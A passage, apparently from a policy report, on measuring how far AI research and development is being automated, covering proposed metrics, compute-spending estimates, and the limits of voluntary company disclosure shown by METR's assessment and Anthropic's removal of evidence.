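| Use of AI by task, linked to firms' output | How much of the gain reaches GDP |

Trials that vary staff and computing power would be expensive. The paper suggests using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expected little from doubling either alone but a lot from doubling both, a software-only acceleration would probably run into a shortage of experiments. Their answers would be opinions, but more informative than staff's reports of how productive they feel.

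The spending data would be especially valuable because existing estimates are incomplete. The same paper cites one estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. No laboratory publishes its spending on running AI systems as researchers, which has probably changed the most since then. Another measure the paper raises is the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would track useful results better than AI's share of tasks.

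In their summary of *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues note that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, so several are needed to make up for each other's weaknesses. They suggest sharing the most sensitive metrics only with governments or outside auditors. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that access to such information depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It also warns that people may be unable to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance.

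METR's assessment shows the limits of voluntary access. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement, and both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal by arguing that explaining the speed-up would help competitors go faster. He acknowledges that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, and promises a report with the company's own analysis.

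That argument is strong for details of algorithms and training methods, but weaker for yearly growth in research spending or how the budget is split among people, experiments and AI researchers. With three or four years of those figures, outsiders could calculate whether progress was still outpacing its inputs without learning how any particular model was made.
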